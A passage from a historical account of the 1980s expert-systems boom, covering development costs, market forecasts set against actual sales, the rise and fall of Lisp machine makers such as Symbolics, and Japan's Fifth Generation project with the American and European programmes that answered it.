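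By a rough calculation, writing an expert system's rules cost more than buying a shell. American Express commissioned an expert system from Inference whose first prototype had 520 rules. At the four hours a rule that Bennett and Engelmore reported for SACON, those rules would take about 2,080 hours, or a full working year, half of it the expert's. At the generous $100,000 a person-year used above for XCON's maintainers, that is more than eight times the price of M.1 and well above the price of KEE. A company could also reuse the shell for a second system, but it had to start the interviews again. The number of rules could also grow after the prototype, as XCON's tripled between its first demonstration and its delivery.

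The vendors tried to teach customers to do this work. IntelliCorp ran apprenticeships and could charge three times the industry average for training, but its own engineers built, or closely helped to build, most of the successful systems that used KEE. Doug Lenat, an AI researcher who advised Inference, told the Computer History Museum meeting that customers generally began by switching off ART's advanced features because they did not understand them. Feigenbaum recalled that when he asked in 1987 what message to take back to America about expert systems, the head of Fujitsu's laboratories replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

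The pioneers disagreed about whether expert systems were taking less work to build. Friedland said that building time fell as the tools and computers improved. Lenat thought that much of the apparent gain came from adapting almost the same system five, ten or twenty times. Brown, who had worked on Teknowledge's custom systems, agreed with Lenat that they were expensive and took a great deal of labour. Nobody gave figures. Both views could be right if tools shortened the programming but did little to shorten the interviews. The saving would then have been smallest on a new subject.

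As a result, the vendors' software business turned into a consulting business. In the second half of 1985, services accounted for half of Teknowledge's sales and software for a quarter. The venture capitalists who had backed some of these companies kept pressing for software products, because another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, while a consulting firm can grow only by hiring.

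### What a corporate AI department did

Large companies often preferred to employ the knowledge engineers themselves. According to Friedland, once expert systems mattered to them, they saw no reason to depend on a "dinky little company" for them. Doing the work in-house also kept the experts' knowledge secret.

The staff of a corporate AI department looked for suitable tasks, chose shells, interviewed the experts and built prototypes. They then had to persuade the managers who ran the work to use the results, and they had to keep the rules up to date. Digital's group for XCON was an early example. IBM started later, in 1984, when it made Herbert Schorr, a computer designer, responsible for AI across the company. According to Time, he looked for easy successes first. The first system, DEFT, diagnosed faults in large disk drives and did well enough to win over IBM's chairman. By the time of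 the article, IBM had 50 systems in use, and Schorr expected the number to double every year for the next few years.

Feigenbaum, the writer Pamela McCorduck and the AI researcher H. Penny Nii collected many such cases in *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), the source of many of the returns quoted for the period. They were not neutral, since Feigenbaum had founded two of the leading vendors and Nii was his wife. They were also looking for successes, and took many of their figures from the managers whose programmes they described.

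DuPont is the best-known case. Ed Mahler, who ran its AI programme, favoured many small systems. He estimated that a typical one took one person-month of work and saved $100,000 a year, and said that about 70 systems in routine use had returned seven times their cost. The book also gives a total of more than 200 systems and a return of about $10 million over four years, while Mahler told Time that he expected 2,000 systems by 1990. At $100,000 each, 70 systems would save $7 million a year, which is consistent with $10 million over four years if they came into use gradually, but 200 systems would save $20 million a year, which is too high. Probably most of the 200 were very new or little used. The figure of 70 is safer, and still implies a good return on about six person-years of work.

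American Express, which had already failed once, spent more on a single system. According to Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, its earlier project was too broad, and the company abandoned it amid complaints that the vendor had promised too much. Inference then used ART to build the Authorizer's Assistant, which was meant to help staff decide whether to approve credit-card purchases. The 520-rule prototype took six months. Phillips cites an internal rate of return of 45 to 67 percent from higher productivity alone, equivalent to earning that much interest on the investment each year.

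Several years later, Dr. Dobb's reported that the program did the work of 700 authorizers and saved tens of millions of dollars. At $30,000 a year each, 700 authorizers would cost $21 million, so the two numbers are consistent, though they may come from the same estimate. *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992) describes a second system that American Express and Inference designed to work alongside the first. This is better evidence that the first system saved money, since a company seldom builds a follow-up to something that has lost it money.

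### The size of the market, forecast and actual

No one counted this market well. Phillips found that reputable magazines gave very different totals for the same year, and the best-known figures also measure different things. The European figures come from INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence* (1986), a market-research report based on interviews with 127 computer users and 52 vendors. The latest figures come from Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), an issue of a trade newsletter that Paul Harmon edited.

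| Figure | What it counts | Year it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| $74 million | Sales of expert systems | 1985 |
| $800 million | The same market, forecast in 1986 | 1990 |
| $2 billion to $12 billion | The whole AI market, forecasts made in 1986 | 1990 |
| About $400 million | The whole AI market, actual revenue | About 1990 |
| Nearly $80 million | AI software and services in France, Italy, Britain and West Germany | 1986 |
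| Over $800 million | The same European market, forecast in 1986 | 1991 |
| $52 million | Mid-sized and mainframe shells sold in the United States | 1989 |
| About $1 billion | Companies' spending on AI, much of it in their own departments | 1985 |

The forecasts for the whole AI market in 1990 were 5 to 30 times too high. The business researcher Grandon Gill, who later traced what became of the early systems, found another forecast, of a $4 billion market, about ten times too high. The $12 billion figure came from Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm that had its own AI centre and so stood to gain from a large market.

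The $800 million forecasts for American expert systems and for European AI software both imply a tenfold rise in about five years, or roughly 60 percent a year. A market as small as this one was in 1985 could grow that fast, and IntelliCorp had just quadrupled its revenue in a year. But extending that rate for five years meant assuming that the early sources of sales would last, and much of the early demand came from companies trying the technology for the first time.

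INPUT's European report argued that, because IBM, Digital and several governments had all invested in AI, either the technology had a serious commercial future or they had all wasted a lot of money. The second possibility deserved more attention. A high proportion of the users interviewed felt they did not know enough about AI to judge its value. A year earlier, INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985) had been much more doubtful. It found few practical applications, attributed most of the excitement to the media and warned buyers that the systems "may not work, and you may not know it."

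Even people with good access to vendors guessed too high. Harmon had expected American companies to buy 7,000 mid-sized shells and 400 mainframe shells in 1989, but he later estimated actual sales at 4,500 and 237. He admitted that his past numbers usually turned out to be a little high when he got better information. Revenue from the two kinds of shell still rose that year from about $35 million to $52 million. That total excludes consulting, hardware and the cheapest PC shells, so it isn't directly comparable with the $800 million forecast, but the missing items would have to be very large to close the gap.

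The $1 billion for 1985 is the hardest figure to check because it covers companies' internal spending. It is compatible with $74 million of sales, since vendors' sales exclude the salaries of corporate AI departments. If most of the billion had gone on staff at $100,000 each, it would have paid for several thousand people, perhaps as many as 9,000. That is conceivable if the figure includes Lisp machines, military contractors and every kind of AI research. It looks too high as an estimate of spending on expert systems alone, and it doesn't measure how many systems anyone used.

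### Two British surveys of working systems

Two pairs of British researchers looked for expert systems in use. One pair, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, updated a 1984 survey in *Expert systems in UK business* for the Alvey Directorate, which ran the British government's programme of computing research. They approached 15 organisations, ten users and five consultancies or software houses, and visited all but one. They chose firms likely to have useful experience, so their sample should have made the technology look more successful than it typically was.

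Most large organisations by then had a project team, but few teams had delivered much. The most experienced teams had 8 to 12 systems in operation and, apart from those at suppliers, existed only in giant corporations. A slightly larger group had two to five, and some famous names in the field had not yet put any system into business use. The working systems were mostly simple and had typically taken three person-months to two person-years to build. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins also supported the finding of Tim Johnson, of the research firm Ovum, that American software on expensive workstations had made very little impact on British business. Companies there mainly used British shells on personal computers.

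The survey probably missed some of the more valuable systems. Companies grew more secretive as a project came closer to giving them a competitive advantage, and interviewees found it easiest to talk about their simplest work. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins thought almost every company had many tasks simple enough for a novice team to automate cheaply, an idea close to Mahler's approach at DuPont. They expected the number of working systems to rise sharply within a year.

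Mingers and Adlam (1989) tested that kind of expectation by searching the published literature for expert systems in actual use. They found few, although many organisations had built prototypes over the previous decade. They noted that unreported systems might well exist, and the secrecy that D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins encountered makes this likely. Harmon estimated that in early 1990 the United States had several hundred medium or large working systems and several thousand smaller ones. In the successful systems that Mingers and Adlam found, good software practice seemed to matter more than the expert-system technology.

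### What the investors were buying

The boom counts as a new regime on the investment indicator, because money, firms and people all arrived within about five years. But the traceable sums are modest. By 1986 the four leading vendors had together raised $72 million, about equal to total expert-systems sales in 1985.

For Ford or General Motors, a few million dollars was a cheap way to find out whether a new technology mattered. Such a bet can make sense even for a company that thinks it will probably fail, so it is weak evidence of what the investor expected. Such spending is also easy to stop. Brad Allen, an early Inference employee, recalled that sales of ART reached about a million dollars a month almost as soon as it shipped. He later called this an illusion, because the buyers were all early adopters and federal money had distorted the market. Once the buyers had learned about the technology,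 he said, they decided either that it was too expensive or that they would do the work themselves.

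## Lisp machines and the computers that replaced them (1980–1993)

Because KEE and ART at first ran only on Lisp machines, most buyers of these shells needed a new computer as well. In *Artificial Intelligence: What Every Mac Programmer Should Know*, Anna O'Connell (1989) put the price at $90,000 for the machine and $60,000 for the software. Four American companies made nearly all Lisp machines. By early 1993, two had gone bankrupt and the other two had left the business, because ordinary computers could run Lisp well enough for much less money.

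### Why Lisp ran badly on ordinary computers

John McCarthy designed Lisp in 1958 for programs that work with symbols and the relations between them, and it became the main language of American AI research. Its basic structure is the list, which is stored in memory as a chain of nodes, each holding the address of an item and the address of the next node. Lists can grow while a program runs. Lisp programs are themselves lists, so one program can write or change another.

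This freedom took memory and computing time. In the 1970s Lisp programmers mostly shared large computers such as Digital's PDP-10. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues explain the PDP-10's limits in *Symbolics, Inc*, a 1998 MIT student paper, drawing on the thesis of Tom Knight, one of the designers of MIT's Lisp machine. The PDP-10 packed both addresses of a node into one 36-bit word, which left 18 bits for each. Eighteen bits can distinguish only 262,144 locations, so a program and all its data had to fit into a little over a megabyte. The compiled instructions were also bulky. A short factorial function took up 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 bits on Knight's machine.

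Lisp also lets any variable hold any type of data. In Fortran or C, the programmer declares beforehand that *x* is, say, a whole number, so the compiler can pick the right instruction for adding to it. When a Lisp program adds *x* and *y*, they may be whole numbers, fractions or, by mistake, lists. An ordinary computer therefore had to run several extra instructions to check their types before adding them.

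Lisp programs constantly create new lists and never explicitly discard old ones. The system periodically has to find and free the memory they no longer use, a process called garbage collection. This could take longer than the program's own computing. Richard Gabriel's *Performance and Evaluation of Lisp Systems* (1985) reports that Boyer, a small theorem-proving program, needed 6.5 seconds of computing and another 11.6 seconds of garbage collection on a Stanford computer of the PDP-10 family.

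### Tags and microcode

A Lisp machine attached a tag to every word of memory, a few extra bits that recorded the type of data in the word. The best-selling model, the Symbolics 3600, had 36-bit words, which left room for both a tag and a long address. When a program added two items, the processor checked their tags during the addition. If both were whole numbers, the sum was ready at once; otherwise the processor switched to a slower routine for that type of data.

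Tags also saved memory. Two of the bits could indicate that the next item of a list was in the next word, so the machine did not need to store its address. This cut the space for long lists by almost half. The tags made garbage collection easier too, because they distinguished addresses from numbers. David Moon, an engineer at Symbolics, wrote a garbage collector that worked mainly on recently created data, most of which a program soon stops using. Russell Noftsker, who ran the company, said programs ran faster with it than with no garbage collection.

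The other main feature was microcode, the tiny steps by which a processor carries out each instruction. Early Lisp machines kept their microcode in rewritable memory, so engineers could change the instruction set by loading new code, as *The Lisp Machine* explains. They used this to build common Lisp operations into the processor. The Lambda, a later model from Lisp Machines Inc., could even translate a user's own program into microcode. That cut the time for Tak, a tiny test made up almost entirely of function calls, from 1.6 seconds to 0.19. Among the systems Gabriel reports on, only a Cray supercomputer and a large IBM mainframe ran Tak faster. Boyer, a test closer to a real program, ran three times as fast in microcode.

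Programmers also liked the machines because they had windows, a mouse and an operating system written entirely in Lisp, and because a programmer could stop a running program, correct it and let it continue. Noftsker, who was selling the machines, claimed that they made a Lisp programmer ten times as productive as other computers did.

### One laboratory, two companies

A technical summary by Symbolics dates the start of MIT's Lisp machine project to 1974. Richard Greenblatt, Jack Holloway and Knight led the work at the university's AI laboratory, which built about 30 machines for its own use. By 1980, Phillips writes, 15 to 20 people there were spending most of their time on the machines, and Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Xerox's research centre wanted some too. MIT did not want to become a manufacturer.

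Greenblatt wanted to start a company without outside investors and pay for its growth from sales. Dan Weinreb's *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* calls this "totally unrealistic" for a computer maker, though Weinreb worked for Symbolics, the rival company. Most of the laboratory's programmers joined Noftsker, its former administrator, who was willing to take venture capital. The split produced two companies in 1980, Noftsker's Symbolics and Greenblatt's Lisp Machines Inc., which sold nearly the same computer.

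Lisp Machines Inc. sold about a dozen machines in its first year, at $100,000 each, but had sold only 23 by the end of 1983. It then had to take outside money, and Texas Instruments bought a quarter of the company. Texas Instruments soon grew frustrated with its partner's manufacturing problems, so it licensed the design and brought out its own machine, the Explorer. Texas Instruments won an order for 400 machines from another MIT laboratory at prices the two smaller companies could not match. Lisp Machines Inc. had raised $40 million by late 1985, although its 1984 sales were only $10 million.

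Symbolics did better. It sold a version of the MIT machine from 1981 and then the 3600, which arrived about a year late. It went public in November 1984. Its early sales figures need some caution, because Phillips reports that in 1984 the company shipped a new model before it worked, to record the sales, and repaired the machines afterwards.

### How big the market was

The trade press estimated sales of Lisp hardware at about $85 million in 1985 and $200 million in 1986. Phillips's sources for these estimates date from June 1985 and August 1986, so neither figure covers a full year of actual sales. The table applies the estimated 1986 market shares to the $200 million.

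| Maker | Share, 1986 | Implied sales | What became of the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | 58% | $116 million | Filed for bankruptcy in January 1993 |
| Lisp Machines Inc. | 13% | $26 million | Filed for bankruptcy in April 1987 |
| Texas Instruments | 12% | $24 million | Discontinued the Explorer in 1991 |
| Xerox | 9% | $18 million | Spun off its AI unit in 1988 and closed it in 1989 |
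| Others | 8% | $16 million | |

The figure for Symbolics is close to the $114 million of revenue, including services, that the company reported for its 1986 fiscal year. Symbolics accounted for more than half of the estimated market, so the estimate for the whole market is probably roughly right too.

Estimates of the number of machines differ much more. Harvey Newquist, who edited an industry newsletter, counted about 7,000 worldwide in 1988, while O'Connell gives 25,000 in the United States alone. Newquist's figure is much more plausible. Even at $35,000 each, O'Connell's price for the cheapest models, 25,000 machines would have cost $875 million, about three times the estimated sales of 1985 and 1986 combined. Xerox sold some models for $10,000 to $16,000, but its share was too small to explain the difference.

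Newquist also suspected that there were by then more Lisp machines than experienced Lisp programmers. Some machines went to companies that had read about AI and, in Phillips's words, "did not know what to do with them". Many others went to researchers on federal contracts. Neither group was likely to keep buying at the same rate.

### How ordinary computers caught up

Gabriel collected his timings between 1981 and 1984 by sending a set of test programs to the people who built Lisp systems, and he published what they reported. Three of the computers compare as follows, in seconds of computing time excluding garbage collection.

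| Computer | Boyer | Tak |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolics 3600 | 11.99 | 0.60 |
| Sun 2/120, a general-purpose workstation | 31.26 | 1.44 |
| Digital VAX-11/780 | 46.79 | 1.83 |

The 3600 was clearly faster than both, but slower on Boyer than the Stanford computer, which took 6.5 seconds. Moon recalled that MIT's shared machine had cost about a million dollars, and dozens of people might use such a computer at once. A Lisp machine gave one person more than half its speed for about a tenth of the price.

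The comparison with the Sun was less favourable. The 3600 ran Boyer 2.6 times as fast as the Sun, so it offered more speed per dollar only if it cost less than 2.6 times as much. Gabriel gives no prices, but Graylin and colleagues report that in 1988 a 3600-series machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000 and a Sun started at $14,000. The cheapest Symbolics therefore cost 2.6 times as much as the cheapest Sun, and the most expensive cost nine times as much. Even at 1985 speeds, Symbolics could at best match the Sun on speed per dollar at these prices, and by 1988 Sun was selling much faster computers.

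This rough calculation leaves out the quality of the Lisp. The Sun figures come from a version whose designers put speed ahead of debugging. Another version, Franz Lisp, ran the Boyer benchmark on a Sun in 38 seconds at its fastest setting but took 216 seconds at its debugging setting. Lisp machine programmers did not have to choose between speed and help with finding errors, which mattered a great deal while they were writing a program and much less once it was finished.

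Better compilers narrowed the gap even on the same hardware. During Gabriel's four-year study, builders of Lisp systems compared results and improved their systems, some of which became two or three times as fast overall. Cagan (1986), at Hewlett-Packard, argued in *The HP AI Workstation* that fast Lisp no longer needed special hardware. He was promoting his employer's product, but he also foresaw that customers would want to write a program on one machine and run it on many cheap ones. A bank, for example, could hardly afford to put a $90,000 computer in every branch to run an expert system.

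NASA researchers Ragharan and Galant ran similar tests on a later Symbolics model, a newer Sun, a Compaq personal computer and other machines (*Analysis of a Benchmark Suite to Evaluate Mixed Numeric and Symbolic Processing*, 1992). The table gives elapsed time in seconds.

| Program | Type of work | Symbolics 3675 | Sun-4 | Compaq 386 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyer | Theorem proving | 31.0 | 7.5 | 27.3 |
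| Browse | Pattern matching, as in a simple expert system | 18.5 | 6.2 | 22.5 |
| Whetstone | Arithmetic | 17.5 | 30.6 | 78.9 |
| Linpack | Linear equations | 138 | 399 | 827 |

On the two programs most like an expert system, the Sun was three to four times as fast as the Symbolics, and the personal computer was about as fast as the Symbolics. These results may exaggerate the gap, because NASA ran every machine on its standard settings, whereas the Symbolics 3600 in Gabriel's study, which took 12 seconds on Boyer, had a carefully tuned garbage collector. NASA did not intend its results as a ranking.

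Symbolics machines were still faster at arithmetic, where tags helped most, because the test programs did not declare their data types. Programmers could add these declarations, which on a large Digital computer cut the Linpack time from 657 seconds to 157. Extra memory cut it further, to 81. Declarations took more work and gave up some of Lisp's flexibility, but they cost much less than a special processor.

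### The fall of Symbolics and its rivals

Lisp Machines Inc. failed first, filing for bankruptcy on April 1, 1987. It had not made a profit since 1980, and in the summer of 1986 the team behind PICON, its expert-system software for industrial plants, had left to start a company called Gensym.

Symbolics lasted longer because it had far more customers to support. Graylin and colleagues give its revenue by fiscal year, in millions of dollars.

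| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

Symbolics' product sales fell by 45 percent in two years, while its income from training, consulting and other services doubled. By 1987, the price of a Symbolics machine had dropped from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, according to Phillips. That is an average decline of about 19 percent a year. Product sales also fell 19 percent in fiscal 1987, so Symbolics may have sold about as many machines as the year before. The 32 percent fall in 1988 was too steep for price cuts alone to explain.

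Graylin and colleagues mainly blame Symbolics' management. The company spent twice the industry average on research, built its own monitors and would not sell its admired software without its hardware. Its board stopped a joint project with Intel that would have let Lisp programs run on cheap personal computers. Noftsker and the company's president, Brian Sear, disagreed about whether to compete with Sun for a broader market, and both were gone by mid-1988.

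These mistakes surely made things worse. But Texas Instruments and Xerox, which had other income and different managers, also gave up on Lisp machines. Knight thought Symbolics would probably have struggled even under better management. Makers of general-purpose processors could spread the cost of each new design over far more buyers, and a specialised company had to keep ahead of them with a few thousand sales at most.

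Symbolics filed for bankruptcy on January 27, 1993. In 1995 a finance company bought nearly all of its remaining assets for about $535,000, less than 0.5% of Symbolics' 1986 revenue. The case ended in 1996 with nothing left for shareholders, according to the company's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (Symbolics, 1996).

### What became cheaper

The price series overstates the fall a little, because the $40,000 machine was probably near the bottom of Symbolics' range, which still went up to $125,000 in 1988. Other prices fell at least as fast. By the end of 1988, Symbolics and Texas Instruments had put their Lisp processors on boards that fitted into an Apple Macintosh, and Symbolics charged $10,900 for its board and software. A brochure from Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory, Feigenbaum's research group, lists 15 Macintoshes with Texas Instruments boards, 34 Explorers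 and only two Symbolics machines.

Companies that wanted an expert system saved more by doing without a Lisp processor altogether. O'Connell estimated that by 1989 a fast personal computer and PC-KEE, the personal-computer version of KEE, together cost $30,000, compared with $150,000 for the original software on a Lisp machine. Other vendors were also moving their shells off Lisp machines.

The same expert system, giving the same answers, became much cheaper to run but not to write. At the rates used above, writing the 520 rules of American Express's first prototype cost about $100,000, whichever computer it ran on. With equipment, the total comes to $250,000 on a Lisp machine and $130,000 on a personal computer. The price of the equipment fell by 80 percent, but the total fell by only 48 percent, and labour rose from 40 percent of the total to 77 percent.

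Faster hardware also did not improve expert systems' answers. With the same rules and database, XCON would have made the same mistakes on a computer ten times as fast.

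## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the programs that answered it (1981–1993)

The governments of Japan and the United States hoped that much faster computers would lead to machines that could reason. Between 1982 and 1993 they spent about $1.4 billion on research toward that goal.

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) held a conference to announce its plan for what it called the fifth generation of computers. By the usual count, the first generation used vacuum tubes and the fourth, which was just arriving, used very dense chips. MITI's planners wanted the fifth to work differently, by drawing conclusions from stored knowledge and dividing the work among many processors.

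### Logic as a programming language

*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reprints much of the official overview by Koichi Furukawa, who worked on the project. The planning committees met more than a hundred times between 1979 and 1981, and also considered supercomputers, workstations and large databases. Their members wanted Japan to do risky, original work instead of just catching up with foreign computer makers. But J. Marshall Unger, in a 1987 book that Phillips summarises, suggested that Japan started the project mainly because Western computers handled Japanese writing badly.

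The planners chose logic programming as the foundation. In a logic programming language such as Prolog, a program consists of facts and rules, and running it means checking whether a statement follows from them. The earlier heating rules would translate almost word for word into Prolog, for example "the pump has failed if hot water is not reaching the radiators and the pump is silent." To check whether the pump has failed, Prolog finds a rule with that conclusion and tries to prove its conditions. This is backward chaining, so the language has a built-in inference engine.

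MITI's planners wanted hardware that performed logical inference directly. They measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS), where one inference is roughly one application of a rule. Logic also seemed to suit parallel computers, which have many processors, because one processor could check whether hot water was reaching the radiators while another checked the pump. This would save little time with three rules, but a program with thousands of rules might keep a thousand processors busy.

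The project aimed to build a prototype computer with about a thousand processors, running at between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). The planners allowed three years for basic technology, four for subsystems and three for the prototype, and MITI later added an eleventh year.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck's *The fifth generation* (1984), a magazine extract from their book of the previous year, reports that the government at first spoke of about $450 million in seed money and expected companies to match or even double it. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) puts actual spending at ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million at 130 yen to the dollar. The yen had risen since 1981, when a dollar bought about 220, so the original $450 million was worth roughly ¥100 billion and MITI spent a little over half of what it had announced.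 Furukawa says MITI covered the entire budget, so the ¥54.15 billion includes no matching money from industry.

### What the Tokyo institute built

The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) opened in April 1982. Most of its roughly forty researchers came on loan from eight electronics companies and two national laboratories, and its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, insisted that they be under thirty-five. When Feigenbaum and McCorduck visited that August, the equipment consisted of a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and some terminals connected to a computer elsewhere. They learned that a minority of the researchers came from companies that expected the project to embarrass Japan and had sent people only under pressure from MITI.

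ICOT's first machine, PSI, was a workstation that ran an extended version of Prolog and had an operating system written entirely in that language. It was roughly the Prolog equivalent of a Symbolics Lisp machine.

The move to parallel machines exposed a problem with Prolog. When several rules might establish the same conclusion, Prolog tries the first and, if it fails, goes back and tries the next. This is awkward with many processors, because going back can mean undoing results that other processors have already used. ICOT therefore based its main language, KL1, on a design in which each rule opens with a test, and the program commits to one rule whose test succeeds and drops the alternatives. This let the processors work in parallel, but it gave up part of what had made logic programming attractive, because programmers now had to write any search through alternatives themselves.

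ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes the finished machines as the most powerful in the world for processing symbols, with about 1,000 processors in total. ICOT's test programs ran several dozen to several hundred times as fast on them as on a single processor. One, a theorem prover, later settled some open problems in a branch of algebra. Another, a legal reasoning system, used the penal code and records of past cases to predict the possible judgments in a new case.

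Furukawa's forecasts imply that one circuit board of these machines ran at about 200,000 LIPS. If the work divided perfectly, a thousand boards would have reached 200 million, near the bottom of the target range.

Ordinary computers soon caught up, as they had with Lisp machines. In November 1993 ICOT released a version of KL1 for standard workstations. Uchida's *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (1994) reports that it ran at 2 million LIPS on a Sun and 3.7 million on one of Digital's newest machines. If the tests are comparable, a single Digital workstation was about as fast as 18 of ICOT's special boards.

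By then MITI had cut the project back sharply. Uchida, writing for ICOT, gives the budget and staff by fiscal year.

| Fiscal year | Budget (billion yen) | ICOT staff | Staff at partner companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7.2 | 90 | 500 |
| 1992 | 3.6 | 60 | 200 |
| 1993 | 1.3 | 40 | 50 |
| 1994 | 1.3 | 40 | 50 |

The 1993 and 1994 figures are for a two-year follow-on project, whose main purpose was to move ICOT's software onto other people's computers. ICOT planned to close in March 1995.

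### What the reviewers said in 1992

ICOT invited foreign researchers to evaluate the project in June 1992. One of them, Shapiro (1992), had designed a language that influenced ICOT's own. He thought ICOT had reached its technical goals, and that its applications showed the practicality of the approach, "but not its conclusive superiority". He blamed this partly on a lack of time and partly on the artificial way ICOT had developed the applications. He thought people who needed such programs should have built them where they would be used.

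Most of the other speakers were more enthusiastic, but their praise should be discounted. Shapiro describes the workshop as psychological warfare on two MITI officials by the "Logic Programming Mafia", whose members stood up one after another to ask for more years of funding.

Gallaire had interests of his own, since he had directed a European laboratory with similar aims. In *Report on FGCS Project*, he held that the project's scientific success was beyond dispute, but he found little real-world use. He was disappointed that the work did not seem to be helping Japan's computer makers directly, even though they had supplied many of the project's people. He expected the companies to use the skills of ICOT's engineers once they started to design parallel computers.

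A committee that MITI set up largely agreed. It rated the research highly but thought the results were too far from what the market needed for companies to turn them into products within a few years.

The project trained people and gave its results away. Uchida counts about 30 researchers who moved from it to major universities between 1991 and 1993, and more than 2,100 people who had copied ICOT's free software by late 1994. The project did much less about the problem expert-system builders had found hardest, getting knowledge out of experts. The head of laboratories at Fujitsu, one of the eight companies behind ICOT, had complained to Feigenbaum about that difficulty.

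### Feigenbaum's campaign

Few Americans read the technical plan, and many more learned about the project from Feigenbaum and McCorduck, who presented it as a threat to the United States. They argued that knowledge was replacing land, labour and capital as the source of national wealth, and that Japan was the first country to act on this. They expected intelligent computers to improve the design and manufacture of everything else Japan sold, so that a lead in computing would become a lead in most industries. They compared existing expert systems to the hand-built motor cars of 1890, and the Japanese to Henry Ford. The United States had invented the technology but had no national plan for it.

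Most of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's evidence concerned Japan. They cited its newspaper circulation, its schools, the foresight of its officials and Fuchi's force of personality. These were reasons to think the Japanese would work hard at the project, but not that anybody knew how to make a computer learn, converse or understand pictures. They addressed that question mainly by pointing to existing expert systems.

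According to Communications of the ACM, Feigenbaum called for a national effort that he likened to a space shuttle program. As a founder of two of the vendors, he stood to gain from such an effort. The campaign attracted interest and money, though Feigenbaum later played down the role of fear of Japan. He told the Computer History Museum meeting that officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had used the Fifth Generation as an "excuse" to get more money for AI work they had long wanted to continue.

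Defenders of the Japanese project argue that its planners never promised what Western readers expected, which is largely true of the technical plan. The planners committed to a target number of processors and a target range of speeds, and ICOT came close to both. In a 1984 interview with Creative Computing, Fuchi stressed the long term and the need for other countries to cooperate.

American readers exaggerated the danger, but the project's public announcement was ambitious. The passages that Feigenbaum and McCorduck quote include the "approaching realization" of automatic translation and "developments and phenomena heretofore undreamed of". Gallaire wrote that he had never believed anyone could carry out very large parts of the plan. Fuchi told the New York Times, in a remark that San José State University reproduces, that critics at the start had thought the project "too reckless".

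### MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT

American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which was operating by 1983. Communications of the ACM gives figures of more than $500 million and 400 researchers for Cyc, the MCC project to write down everyday knowledge, but these are more plausible for the whole consortium. Doug Lenat, who led Cyc, estimated that it would take about 2,000 person-years. That would cost $200 million at $100,000 per person-year, the generous rate used earlier for other projects. MCC was in decline by 1994, when Cyc moved to a private company.

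The Science Research Council cut British AI funding after a hostile 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill, and the field took about ten years to recover. Britain's response to the Fifth Generation project, the Alvey program, began in 1983 with £200 million from the government and £150 million from industry over five years. Phillips lists five research areas: knowledge-based systems, two kinds of chip research, software engineering and speech. An equal split would have given knowledge-based systems £70 million, but the true share was probably smaller because chips are expensive to develop. As in the surveys of British companies described earlier, there were many teams but few working systems. Phillips adds that British researchers seldom started companies to sell what they had developed.

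The European Community launched ESPRIT in 1984. Its first phase cost about 1.5 billion ECU, the Community's accounting currency, and companies paid half. Expert systems came under only one of its five headings; the others were chips, software, office systems and factory automation. The Community was able to renew the program into the 1990s, after interest in expert systems collapsed, because most of the work had never depended on them.

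### Strategic Computing and its assumption

The largest response came from DARPA. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), the agency spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993 in pursuit of machine intelligence. That is more than twice what MITI spent on the Fifth Generation project, which had alarmed Americans. DARPA commissioned the book, disputed who would control its findings and then withdrew funding before it was finished. Roland and Shiman never saw all of the agency's files, but they interviewed many of the program's leading figures.

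Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drew the program as a pyramid. Services for designing and making chips were at the bottom, with new chips, new computers and AI software above them, and intelligent machines at the top. Each layer was supposed to supply the next. Kahn wanted to fund the layers and let uses emerge, but DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would never pay for something called a "technology base". Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how Cooper put three military applications at the centre of the proposal, one for each service. The army would get a self-driving vehicle, the air force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the navy a system to help commanders plan battles.

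DARPA based the program on the assumption that existing methods in expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and needed only faster hardware. This was a reasonable guess in 1983, given how small researchers' machines had been. Feigenbaum had begun Dendral on a computer with about 130 kilobytes of memory. DARPA planned to have machines by 1992 that performed a billion arithmetic operations a second.

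### One expert system for every purpose

DARPA planned for expert systems to grow from about 2,000 rules, applied at 50 to 100 a second, to 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second. XCON had applied about seven a second in 1980. DARPA also wanted a new kind of shell, which Roland and Shiman call a generic expert system, so general that a programmer could load the rules for flying, logistics or naval tactics and start work.

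Ronald Ohlander, the naval officer who managed AI at DARPA, received fifty proposals in 1984. He chose five groups to work on particular problems, such as reasoning with uncertain facts or explaining conclusions, and Teknowledge to build the general shell. A senior colleague, Lynn Conway, insisted on a second contractor for the shell, so he added IntelliCorp. DARPA gave its most ambitious expert-systems work to two start-ups a few miles apart, both of which Feigenbaum had helped found.

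IntelliCorp promised to extend KEE so that it would reason about several hypothetical situations at once, plan its own work, take shortcuts when they appeared and justify its results. Researchers had worked on each feature separately, but nobody had combined them. Teknowledge promised ABE, a system that would let different programs, languages and styles of reasoning work together.

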